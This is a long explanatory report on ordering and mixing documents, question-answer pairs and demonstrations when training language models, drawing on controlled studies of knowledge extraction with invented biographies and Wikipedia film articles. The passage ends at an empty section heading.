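# Mixing and Ordering Descriptive Documents, Question-Answer Pairs and Demonstrations in Language Model Training

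## Documents, questions, demonstrations and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions fit a body of text. A developer who wants the finished model to use a fact or follow a rule without a reminder in the prompt has to train it into the weights. The training data can include documents that describe the fact or rule, questions about it with short answers, and transcripts of an assistant acting on it. Many training programmes use all three, and their order changes what a model can later extract from the documents.

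Take an invented assistant, Petrel, whose developers want it to admit uncertainty. They might write a document with this passage in it:

> Petrel tells people when it is unsure. If it half-remembers a date, it gives the date, adds that it may be wrong, and names a source where the date can be checked. Its developers want this because people act on what they take to be facts.

A descriptive document is ordinary prose, like the Petrel passage, that states facts, rules or traits. The Petrel passage is also a persona document, a narrower type that describes how an AI assistant behaves, what it values and why.

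A question-answer pair covers a single point from the same content. The question might be "What does Petrel do when it half-remembers a date?" and the answer "It gives the date and warns that it may be wrong."

A demonstration is a chat or tool-use transcript in which the assistant behaves as intended. Here a user asks when a small town built its town hall. The assistant replies that it believes the year was 1874 but could be off by several years, and that the county archive would have the exact year. The transcript doesn't have to contain the name Petrel or the word "uncertain", and nothing in it explains why the assistant answers this way.

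The categories overlap somewhat. A document that narrates the town hall conversation contains a demonstration in prose. For this reason, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, prepared separate sets of documents, some with worked examples of a rule and some with only a qualitative description of it. Demonstrations can also include the assistant's reasons. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used such transcripts alongside documents in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic. They valued documents partly because prose can follow a line of thought at length, without the turn-taking of a conversation.

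### The two losses

A loss function measures how badly the model predicted a training example, and training changes the weights so as to lower it. For a document $d$, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, used the average negative log-likelihood over all tokens:

$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t=1}^{|d|}\log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the average runs over the answer alone:

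$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

The bars denote the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicts every token with certainty.

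Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Wikipedia article on the film *Oppenheimer*, which includes the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame". The document loss covers every word of that sentence, including "was" and "by". The sentence does not name the film, so the model has to infer it from earlier in the article. The matching question asks who handled the editing of *Oppenheimer*, and its loss covers only the editor's name. A low document loss therefore means that the model can continue the article given the preceding words, while a low answer loss means that it can produce the name when asked the question. Neither loss measures what the model does in other situations.

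The answer loss is also sparse. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inject, Align, Recover* that only the facts somebody chose to ask about contribute to it. Jiang and colleagues generated an average of 4.93 questions per article, so statements those questions didn't cover had no influence on that part of the training. The document loss is denser, but it gives the model no practice in answering questions.

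Demonstrations use the answer loss with a longer target. The loss is computed on the assistant's tokens, with the user's messages as context. How to average over those tokens is a separate decision. If each example counts equally under the formulas above, a five-token answer has the same influence as a five-hundred-token document, so each answer token has a hundred times the weight of a document token. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, instead averages over all the assistant tokens in a micro-batch (a small group of examples that the hardware processes together), so a long reply outweighs a short one.

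Describing a mixture as "half questions" is ambiguous unless the unit is stated. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted entries and mainly used two biographies for every eight questions. Baines and colleagues counted tokens and matched their synthetic documents one to one with replay. Replay is data from an earlier stage that a developer includes in a later one to limit forgetting. Jiang and colleagues kept documents and questions in separate batches of 256. Because a batch of questions holds far fewer tokens, they set the initial learning rate for questions to a sixth of the rate for documents. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change.

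The same kind of content can also be trained on in different formats and with the loss on different tokens. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), every training example is a short chat in which the user asks for a story and the assistant's whole reply is the story. Kou and colleagues similarly train their model to reproduce source documents after a short reading instruction. Both studies train on continuous prose, but in a chat format and with the prompt masked out of the loss. The phrase "trained on documents" can therefore describe different setups, and readers should check which one the developers used.

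### The stages and their names

Developers train in stages, each with its own data and often its own objective.

| Stage | Usual material | What drives the weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text such as web pages, papers and code | Loss on every token |
| Midtraining | Selected or synthetic documents, often mixed with general text | Loss on every token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations and question-answer pairs | Loss on the assistant's tokens |
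| Preference tuning (in some pipelines) | Pairs of better and worse responses | The relative probability of the two responses |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with responses that the model itself produces | A reward for each response |

The early stages produce a base model, which continues text but has had little or no training as an assistant. Post-training covers supervised fine-tuning and every later stage. Instruction tuning is general-purpose supervised fine-tuning on examples from many kinds of task. Researchers sometimes add a stage of benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless, unrelated data, to test whether an earlier effect lasts.

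*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete picture of the relative sizes of the training stages, since the team at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models for every stage. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining for 100 billion. A stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens then extended the length of text the model can handle, and post-training followed. For the larger model, midtraining took about a day and a half out of roughly 56 days. One practical reason to add new documents during midtraining is that a developer can repeat this short stage without repeating pretraining. The Olmo team also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix, so the usual order of documents early and demonstrations late is only a tendency.

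Unlike the other stages, reinforcement learning gives the model no text to imitate. In the OLMo 2 study, a checking program scores the model's responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones in each group more probable, with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Only responses the model produces can receive a reward, so documents from an earlier stage can affect this process by changing which responses the model tends to produce.

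The document stage has no settled name. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that "midtraining" has no standard definition and define it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised with general data and is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a pretrained model on new documents, which Liu and colleagues treat as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general data. The term "midtraining" may be recent. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

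Work on AI character and safety has added more terms. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues reserve "midtraining" for the last tenth of base-model training and use "alignment pretraining" for the whole effort to shape a model's dispositions through pretraining data. Baines and colleagues use the term "alignment midtraining", and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses it for a different recipe. OpenAI's researchers trained only on alignment documents, which would be continued pretraining under Liu and colleagues' definition.

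Kutasov and colleagues prefer "synthetic document fine-tuning" for training on model-written documents that describe a target fact, rule or trait. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, use both that term and "midtraining" for the same step. Other terms are "document tuning", used in *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs*, and "extended pretraining", used in *DKL* (2026), a paper on adding knowledge to chat models. "Synthetic" refers to who wrote the text and "midtraining" to its place in the sequence, so both names can apply to one run. The names are less useful for comparing two runs than the checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) each run started from, the share of general text, the number of tokens, and the training that followed.

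### Reciting, recalling and acting

A model trained on the Petrel passage might be able to use it in any of several ways, and each needs a separate test.

A model trained on a passage might recite it, meaning continue it from its opening words. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a model can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with Hodgenville because it has stored that string of words, yet have no answer when asked which city Lincoln was born in. To answer, it has to recall the fact from a prompt that is worded differently. Knowledge extraction usually means answering a question from the weights alone about something the model has seen only in documents. If the same question was in the training data, a correct answer may be recitation, so Allen-Zhu and Li test the model on people whose biographies were in the training data but whose question-answer pairs were not.

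Acting on a description is different from both. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this with fictitious chatbots. Some training documents state that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, and others that a company named Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then prompt the model to answer a question about the weather as Latent AI's chatbot would. The prompt does not mention German, the training data contains no examples of Pangolin's replies, and the model may not write out any reasoning first. It must combine the two statements and reply in German. They describe this as moving from declarative information to procedural knowledge. In an easier version, the prompt names Pangolin, so the model needs only the first statement.

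Persona documents add a difficulty, because the model has to apply the description to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt, who has amnesia, reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but does nothing because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise answer every question about Petrel and still bluff when a user asks about the town hall, since nothing in that request connects it with Petrel. Kutasov and colleagues check for this gap by asking some questions both about what Claude (Anthropic's assistant) thinks and about what "you" think.

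Baines and colleagues tested what their models say about rules separately from how they act on them. The models work as dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs under a fictional charter. One group of tests measures whether the model knows what the clauses say, recites the charter, and claims to prefer rules to profit. Another measures which crew it picks when the charter calls for one that is not the cheapest. Some clauses appear in the documents but never in the demonstrations. These held-out rules are the most informative for judging the documents' effect, because imitating the demonstrations cannot by itself explain why a model follows them.

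### Possible arrangements

Any arrangement involves two groups of documents. Suppose a firm has a shelf of old manuals, with question-answer pairs for each, and one new manual with none. It wants a model that can answer questions about the new manual. Those questions are the test, so they must stay out of training. Jiang and colleagues used 1,720 film articles in place of the old manuals and 256 in place of the new one. The firm can vary when the old questions, the old manuals and the new manual enter training.

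Jiang and colleagues describe a standard recipe in which the model trains on all the documents and then on question-answer pairs. When the goal is to teach a character rather than facts, persona documents come first and demonstrations follow. Kutasov and colleagues follow documents with chat transcripts and then, in some runs, reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues put general instruction tuning between the documents and the demonstrations of the task. A developer who chooses this order has to find out whether the model can answer questions using facts it learned before it saw any questions, and how much of the documents' effect remains at the end of training.

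Pre-instruction-tuning reverses the order and puts questions first. The model trains on the old questions, sometimes together with the old manuals, before it sees the new manual. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that question-answer pairs are simple and documents cluttered, so a model that already knows how people ask for facts might store them more usefully. However, practice on questions about films may not help a model learn from a manual about pumps. Training on a long stretch of raw prose also risks damaging the model's ability to answer questions at all. *DKL* starts from this problem, since developers who train a chat model on more documents usually have to repeat the instruction tuning.

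In mixed training, documents and question-answer pairs go into one run. Allen-Zhu and Li drew biographies and questions at random, so neighbouring entries did not have to concern the same person. With this method, developers choose the proportions of each kind of material instead of the order. All the material must be available at the start, which is awkward for a firm that issues a new manual every month. One also cannot tell from a successful run whether the questions helped the model store the documents or the other way round.

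Interleaving example by example uses a single training run, ordered so that each document comes directly before or after its own questions. Jiang and colleagues distinguished two forms. In the interleaved form, the run cycles through the whole collection three times, keeping the chosen order in each pass. In the grouped form, all three repetitions of a document's questions appear together, next to all three repetitions of the document. It is not yet settled whether the order within a pair matters, or only the spacing of the repetitions. Batch size limits how finely the order can be controlled, because all the examples in a batch contribute to a single weight update and their order within the batch has no effect.

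Alternating stages return to a kind of material the model has already seen. One of Jiang and colleagues' sequences starts with old questions, moves to old questions with their manuals, and ends with the new manual. Another brings the new manual back during the question stage, as a check on forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, groups reordering and interleaving as ways to change when different types of knowledge become established in the weights. Each return uses compute and may undo part of the previous stage, so the developer needs to know how many rounds are worth running and which material should come last.

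## Mixing documents with questions about them in a single run

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people to study mixed training without test questions leaking into the training data. A program drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and added the city of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote a six-sentence biography, one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Apart from the employer and its city, no attribute gives any clue to another, so a model that names the right university has recalled it rather than worked it out from the birth city.

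They trained small models from scratch on only this material. The training data includes a biography of every person, but only half the people have question-answer pairs, six each. The test consists of the same six questions about the other half, and only an exact match counts as correct.

### One person under two training orders

Anya Briar Forger and Carlos Jameson Stokes are two of the invented people. Forger's biography gives her birth date, her birthplace (Princeton), her Communications degree from MIT and her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park, in that order. Stokes worked for United Airlines Holdings in Chicago. Suppose the half with questions includes Stokes but not Forger.

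Mixed training puts both biographies and the six questions about Stokes, including which company Stokes worked for, into the same run in random order. After training, the model has to name the company Forger worked for, which it could have learned only from her biography. With one biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about people in Forger's half.

In the sequential order, the model first trains on the biographies alone until it predicts the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, given the text before it. It can then complete Forger's biography from any sentence. Next, it trains on questions about Stokes and the other people in his half and learns to answer nearly all of them, but it usually fails when asked about Forger's employer. Average accuracy on her half was 9.7%, which overstates what the model could recall. Accuracy on birth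 dates was 33%, which contributes 5.5 of the 9.7 points. For the work city, a model that always answered New York would be right 13.7% of the time.

Longer training and a larger model didn't solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a model of 682 million parameters, more than five times the size of their standard one, with 1,350 passes over the biographies. They also tried many fine-tuning settings, including low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Accuracy rose only slightly with LoRA, so forgetting during the question stage is unlikely to be the main cause. The mixed run also covered the biographies fewer times than the sequential run, roughly 110 against about 540, because it lasted only as many steps as the sequential run's biography stage and most of its tokens were questions.

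Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives the two-to-eight ratio of biographies to questions in entries. Each 512-token training sequence contained either biographies or questions. Since a biography averages 73 tokens and a question with its answer far fewer, the model trained on many more than four questions for each biography. By comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note, only 2% of the training tokens for Llama, Meta's language model, came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Raising the share of questions improved accuracy on unseen people, especially when the biographies had little variety.

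### Varying the biographies instead

The sequential order can succeed if the model trains on several versions of each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and training settings fixed and changed only the first-stage biographies.

| Biographies in the first stage | Accuracy on unseen people after question fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
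| Five per person, reworded, fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

Reordering helped more than rewording in this dataset, but only when the same person's facts appeared in several orders. One shuffled biography per person was worse than one in the standard order. All the versions had the same amount of training, so the gain came from variety rather than extra training.

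Mixed training depended very little on such variety. Rewording can therefore substitute for mixing, at least for these facts. With five varied biographies, sequential training exceeded the 86.6% that mixed training reached with one. In their companion paper on using stored knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li repeat the 9.7% and 96.6% figures and give the mixed result as over 85%. Some later work gives 88.6%, apparently a misquotation of 86.6%.

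### Where the model stores an attribute

The proposed explanation is that the model can learn to predict Forger's employer without linking it to her name. In a biography with a fixed order, her name, birth date, birthplace, university and major all come before the employer. The model can link "Meta Platforms" to her name, but linking it to her birth date and university together gives an equally low document loss. A question contains only the name and the kind of fact wanted, so the link through birth date and university doesn't help the model answer it. The birth date is an exception because only the name ever comes before it, which fits the much higher accuracy on birth dates.

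Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. They froze a model trained on biographies, fed it a biography, and trained probes to predict each attribute from the activations at six points in the text. The probes were linear, apart from a small adjustment to the input embeddings. If a probe can predict the employer from the activations directly after the name, the model has already linked the two.

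For models trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the employer probe's accuracy stayed at about 2%, close to guessing, until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. For models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it was close to 100% before the text had mentioned any attribute. A second kind of probe received only the person's name. Across all versions of the dataset, its accuracy closely tracked accuracy on the questions after fine-tuning.

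These probes tested models trained only on biographies, so they explain why the sequential order fails better than why mixing works. To explain mixing, Allen-Zhu and Li rely on the order in which abilities appeared during training. Accuracy rose first on questions about Stokes's half, then on the biographies of that half. Accuracy on the biographies of Forger's half took considerably longer to rise, and accuracy on questions about her half rose last.

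They suggest that the questions first teach the model to attach Stokes's employer to his name, because nothing else in the question identifies him. The model then connects this knowledge with his biography, and finally stores facts the same way for people who appear only in biographies. They compare this to a student who studies from past exam papers and looks up the answers in the textbook. But the model probably learns in this order partly because questions make up a high share of the training data. If a question and its answer take about 20 tokens, the model trained on each question roughly five times as often as on each biography, and would tend to learn the questions first for that reason alone.

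Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on mixing in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on one fixed-order biography for each of 10,000 invented people, and on questions about half of them. Mixed training beat sequential training by more than 38 points on questions about the other half, although models trained either way could complete the biographies. They then trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from the models' activations on shortened biographies. Given only the name and the phrase introducing the job, the classifiers reached 81.6% of the accuracy they had with the whole preceding biography in a Llama model with mixed training, and 47.8% in the sequentially trained one. So mixing made the model rely more on the parts of a biography that a question also contains.

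Zhang and colleagues trace this to the gradients, which indicate how training would change the activations to reduce the loss. In mixed training, the biography loss and the question loss pushed the activations for correctly recalled people in nearly the same direction throughout. In sequential training, the two directions diverged during the biography stage and never fully aligned afterwards. For occupation, the activations themselves were also sufficiently similar across the two formats for 76% of unseen people after mixed training, compared with 20% after sequential training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the shortened biographies, because the method for selecting which dimensions of the activations to compare favoured those that separated successful from failed recall, which builds in some of the separation.

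*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why questions about Stokes affect how the model stores facts about Forger. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on varied biographies without any questions and found a long plateau during which the models had learned which attributes were common but not who had them. Meanwhile, the models developed attention patterns that connect an attribute to the tokens of the person's name. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.) When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. A model apparently needs to learn only once how to retrieve an attribute from a name, and can then do so for everyone. Questions about half the people could plausibly help it learn this,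 though the experiment did not test that.

### Choosing between questions and rewordings

These results favour mixing for a firm that has only one version of each document and can't safely reword it. The firm would need questions for a substantial share of the documents, covering the kinds of fact people will later ask about. A firm that can produce several good versions of every document can leave the questions for a later stage. It could also mix questions in with those versions, since added variety did not harm mixed training.

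Allen-Zhu and Li report that small language models are adequate for rewording, because the rewriting model doesn't have to know the facts. Even translating the biographies into French raised the sequential result to about 40%. Repeating the person's full name in every sentence also made the model encode facts closer to the name. With single, fixed-order biographies, it raised the accuracy of the employer probe from about 2% to more than 50% at a point well before the text mentions the employer. The six facts about a person can come in any order, but shuffling sentences is riskier outside this dataset, where some documents depend on their order, such as instructions for dismantling a pump.

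The number of versions of a document is a poor measure of their variety. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compared several ways of generating training text from a source document, and found that plain paraphrases of the same document overlapped heavily with one another, as did synthetic questions. The more effective methods generally produced more varied text. Synthetic questions covered the largest share of the tested facts, but they led to lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which generates longer, more diverse documents.

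Some texts, such as contracts or poems, have to keep their exact wording. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, varied only the formatting, by adding quotation marks, indentation or extra spaces. They trained Qwen 2 1.5B, a small pretrained model, on one biography per person. Before any fine-tuning on questions, accuracy was 7.1% with the plain text and 24.3% with the formatting changes. The benefit was much smaller after fine-tuning on questions, when formatting changes combined with a modified optimiser raised accuracy from 52.8% to 57.9%. Changing the formatting is therefore at best a partial substitute for rewording.

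A firm could also reword only some of its documents. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people kept a single shuffled biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, accuracy on questions about the original people was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 10.0%.

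The two groups' biographies had to be similar in form for the full benefit, and adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have the same effect. There were also as many celebrities as people they helped, and the celebrities had five times as many biographies. The result therefore does not show that rewording a few manuals is enough for a large collection.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) applies a similar design to real documents. Four language models rewrote every official clinical guideline in the collection, both as paraphrases and as encyclopedia-style articles. The developers generated question-answer pairs for only 89 guidelines and withheld questions about the rest for testing. The resulting corpus had about 70 million tokens, thirteen times as many as the original guidelines but still tiny compared with the data for pretraining a model.

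### Replications and challenges

Other studies have also found that mixing works. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained models of 20, 124 and 210 million parameters on biographies and questions together to study how models forget. The models were roughly 80% accurate on questions about people who had no questions in the training data. This score gave credit for partial overlap with the correct answer, so it is not directly comparable with the 86.6% for exact matches. Zhang and colleagues extended the result from models trained from scratch to larger, pretrained models.

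The near-total failure of the sequential order is less general, and is often milder in a model already pretrained on varied text. Zhu and colleagues trained two pretrained models on one biography for each of 1,000 people, then on questions about half of them. On questions about the other half, Qwen 2 1.5B reached 52.8% and the larger Llama 2 7B reached 89.6%. Their test was harder than Allen-Zhu and Li's in one respect, because it used five phrasings of each question instead of the phrasing from training, but the models had a hundred times fewer people to remember. They didn't include a mixed run, so the experiment doesn't show how much Llama 2 would have gained from one.

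*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that varied wording is necessary. The researchers first made pretrained models memorise bare facts, each consisting of a name, a meaningless marker and the answer. For example, every fact about someone's mother used the same marker between the person's name and the mother's name. After the models had made 20 passes over 100 facts of each type, the researchers fine-tuned them on 50 of each 100, using a single natural phrasing such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Qwen2.5-1.5B then reached 76% accuracy on facts outside the fine-tuning set. All eight models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially after fine-tuning.

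In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, more repetition in the first stage led to better recall after the second. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed after more than a thousand passes, but the probing explanation would predict different results from the two kinds of training text. In Wu and colleagues' data, only the name and the marker come before the answer, so the model cannot link a mother to a birth date or a university. When they removed the marker and trained on names and answers alone, the later fine-tuning no longer carried over to other facts. A model seems to need a direct link from the subject and the type of fact to the answer. Varied wording can create that link, and short statements that name their subject may also do so.

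### How far the biography results reach

The original experiments are unusually well controlled, but the task is narrow. Scale seems to matter little within this task, as Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with data on up to 20 million people and models of a billion parameters. The kind of fact tested is a more serious limit. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that two of the main controlled studies used only biographical facts, and that they disagree about the benefit of paraphrasing.

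The answers are also short and mostly come from closed lists of 100 majors, 200 birth cities, 263 employers and 300 universities. By the time of the test, the model will have produced almost every possible employer as the answer to a question about someone else, so it has to select the right one for Forger but not compose a new answer. A question about why Petrel admits uncertainty has no such list of answers, and an exact-match score would be of little use.

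The original runs also contained no other text, whereas a developer will usually add new documents to a much larger mixture. The new documents' share of that mixture then matters too, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that longer training barely helps when the share is too low.

A model that can recall a person's attributes from their name may still fail to recall the name from the attributes. In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li asked models to name a person from a full description of their attributes. Accuracy was close to zero under both mixed and sequential training, even with heavily varied biographies. It improved only when some of the training biographies gave attributes before the name. A firm whose users will describe a fault and ask which pump has it should therefore include documents that describe the fault before naming the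 pump.

A model that can give someone's full birth date may fail to give the year alone, because it learned the year as the continuation of the month and day. Simple operations on a recalled fact are also difficult. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could recall birth dates almost perfectly and trained it on the birth months of 10,000 people to say whether each month was even or odd. Its accuracy on other people was about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 94% when the model wrote out the month before answering.

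## Training on questions before the documents

Mixed training requires every document to be available at the start. With pre-instruction-tuning, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model could instead be trained once on questions about older documents, then learn each new document from its text alone.

The researchers used the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They chose articles from Wikipedia's "2023" category because the models were unlikely to know the facts in them. To save compute, they kept only each article's opening section. They then had a publicly available language model write questions and answers from it.

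In the table, "new" refers to the 256 film articles in the test set and "old" to the other 1,720, although both groups concern 2023. Training included questions about the old articles but not the new ones. An arrow marks the start of the next training phase, and a plus sign joins materials used in the same phase. Each score is the percentage of questions about the new articles that the model answered exactly.

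| Training sequence | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| New articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| Old articles + new articles → old questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Old questions + old articles + new articles | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Old questions → new articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Old questions → old articles → new articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Old questions + old articles → new articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Old questions → old questions + old articles → new articles | 48.1 | not reported |

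With the relevant article in the prompt, the untrained models scored 72.2% and 78.2%, much higher than even the best training sequence achieved. The researchers kept 64 question-answer pairs in the phases that otherwise contained only documents. Without them, the models stopped answering in the expected format.

The best sequence beat the standard order by 17.8 points on the 7B model. Training on the same material but with the questions first (old questions, then old articles, then new articles) added only 2.2 points on the 7B model and 8.2 on the 70B model. Putting the old questions and old articles into one phase added a further 12.9 points on the 7B model and 8.1 on the 70B model. When they were in separate phases, the model had forgotten most of the old answers by the time it reached the new articles.

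Training on more film articles doesn't explain the gain either. A 7B model trained on the old articles and then the new ones, with no question phase, scored 26.9%, slightly below the model trained only on the new ones.

### Low document loss, poor answers

The model that scored 27.6% on the questions had practically memorised the new articles, with a perplexity on them close to 1. Jiang and colleagues call this failure to answer questions about memorised documents the "perplexity curse".

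Accuracy kept rising as perplexity on the documents approached 1, but runs that had all reached a perplexity of 1 still differed in accuracy, so the document loss could not be used to identify the better ones. Runs with more passes or a higher learning rate usually did better, up to a rate at which the model overfitted. Heavier training also made the models worse at answering an older set of general-knowledge questions.

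Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) provide an even clearer example in *Self-Tuning*. They trained one Llama 2 7B model on new Wikipedia biographies together with exercises generated from them. It reached a perplexity of 1.08 and answered 12.1% of the test questions correctly. Another model, first trained on older biographies, reached a similar perplexity of 1.11 but answered 31.5% correctly.

Recall can fall while the loss is still improving. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages. After every pass, they asked the models ten questions about each of 100 people and places. Perplexity fell steadily, but recall rose and then fell. OLMo 7B's recall rose from roughly 41% to a peak of 49% after two passes, then declined. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 passes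 on only the 100 main pages, recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed.

This conflicts with the steady improvement in the film experiments, where the 7B model made ten passes over the new articles. But the setups differ. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA on instruction-tuned models and gave credit for partly correct answers. The right number of passes may therefore depend on the setup. Developers need to test recall with questions during the run, because they can't judge from the document loss when to stop.

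### Order and spacing

When old questions and old articles share a phase, it is unclear which helps the model learn the other. Jiang and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by fixing the order within that phase. They compared the grouped arrangement, which keeps the three repetitions together, with the interleaved arrangement, which spreads them over three passes. In every case, the new articles follow in a separate phase.

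| Arrangement | Questions before their article | Questions after their article |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 38.2 | 27.2 |
| Interleaved | 45.9 | 43.2 |

The researchers conclude that a model should learn how people ask for facts before it learns to absorb complicated documents. The grouped scores support this, since putting questions first gave an 11-point advantage. With questions last, the score was about the same as for the new articles alone, so the old material did not help.

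Interleaving matters at least as much as putting the questions first. It added 7.7 points when the questions came first and 16 points when they came last. Interleaved training with questions last also beat grouped training with questions first by 5 points, so a developer who can do only one of the two is better off spreading out the repetitions.

The interleaved comparison is also a weak test of order. If each article comes before its questions in a repeating cycle, the model has already trained on the questions when it returns to the article from the second pass onwards. In effect, the two orders differ only on the first pass, which may be why the gap is just 2.7 points.

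If grouping puts three copies of a question in the same batch, they contribute to a single weight update, much like one pass in which the question counts three times. In a separate test, reducing the combined phase from three passes to one lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 33.3%, which is between the two grouped scores. Increasing it to five or ten passes added only about a point. Some of the apparent benefit of interleaving may therefore come from more separate updates on each example.

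A better test of order is to add a questions-only phase either before or after the combined phase. The 7B model scored 48.1% with the extra phase first, 44.4% with it last, and 45.4% without it. Extra practice on questions can't explain the difference between the two orders, because both include it. But the gap is modest for a test of roughly 1,260 questions, and sampling error could account for part of it.

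For a developer, training on the questions and their articles together, several times, before the new articles matters much more than the exact order within that combined phase. Ordinary mixing reached 45.4%, within a percentage point of the strict question-first cycle.

### Simpler explanations

Forgetting the new articles during the final question phase is not the main reason the standard order does badly. When Jiang and colleagues included the new articles in that phase as well, accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 30.3% without them.

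Questions may also help merely by showing the model which words in a document are important. To test this, the researchers trained on the new articles with full weight on words that appear in the answers, such as the editor's name, and half weight on everything else. The correct answer then appeared somewhere in the model's output for 32.7% of questions, compared with 31.6% under ordinary document training and 51.2% after pre-instruction-tuning. The weighting had almost no effect even though the researchers used the test answers to choose the important words. However, a two-to-one weighting is fairly mild, so the experiment doesn't rule out every version of this explanation.

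In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give more direct evidence that a model can learn how to respond to a request before it learns the fact. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages on facts about invented countries and their capitals. In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 facts only as statements of the form "The capital of A is B". The other copy read the same facts as statements and in four more forms, including a question and a short dialogue. Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

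Afterwards, both copies could complete statements about the new capitals almost perfectly. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the statement-only copy was never right, while the other copy was right 97.7% of the time. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference.

The first stage didn't have to contain true or closely related facts. Accuracy on list items was 63.9% when the first stage paired every country with the wrong capital, and 90.0% when it was about currencies.

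Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's activations immediately before the answer. In the statement-only copy, they replaced the activations from a list item with those from a statement. Accuracy on list items rose from 0% to 96.3%, so the model had stored the facts but could not retrieve them when prompted with a list item.

In another experiment, they shifted these activations while the model was learning the new facts, then tested it without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%. This fits the idea behind pre-instruction-tuning, since the model's state while it reads a fact affects which requests can later retrieve it.

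However, the list item differed from one of the forms in the first stage, "Capital of X:", only by an added hyphen. On a less similar prompt, "X's capital is", the broader first stage raised accuracy only from 3.9% to 16.5%. The facts were also single sentences, which are much easier to learn from than a Wikipedia article.

That difference may explain why training on questions alone greatly improved Pythia's results but added only one point for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 could already respond to questions. It still had to learn to connect questions to facts in their articles, which requires training on both together.

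### Other subjects and real users

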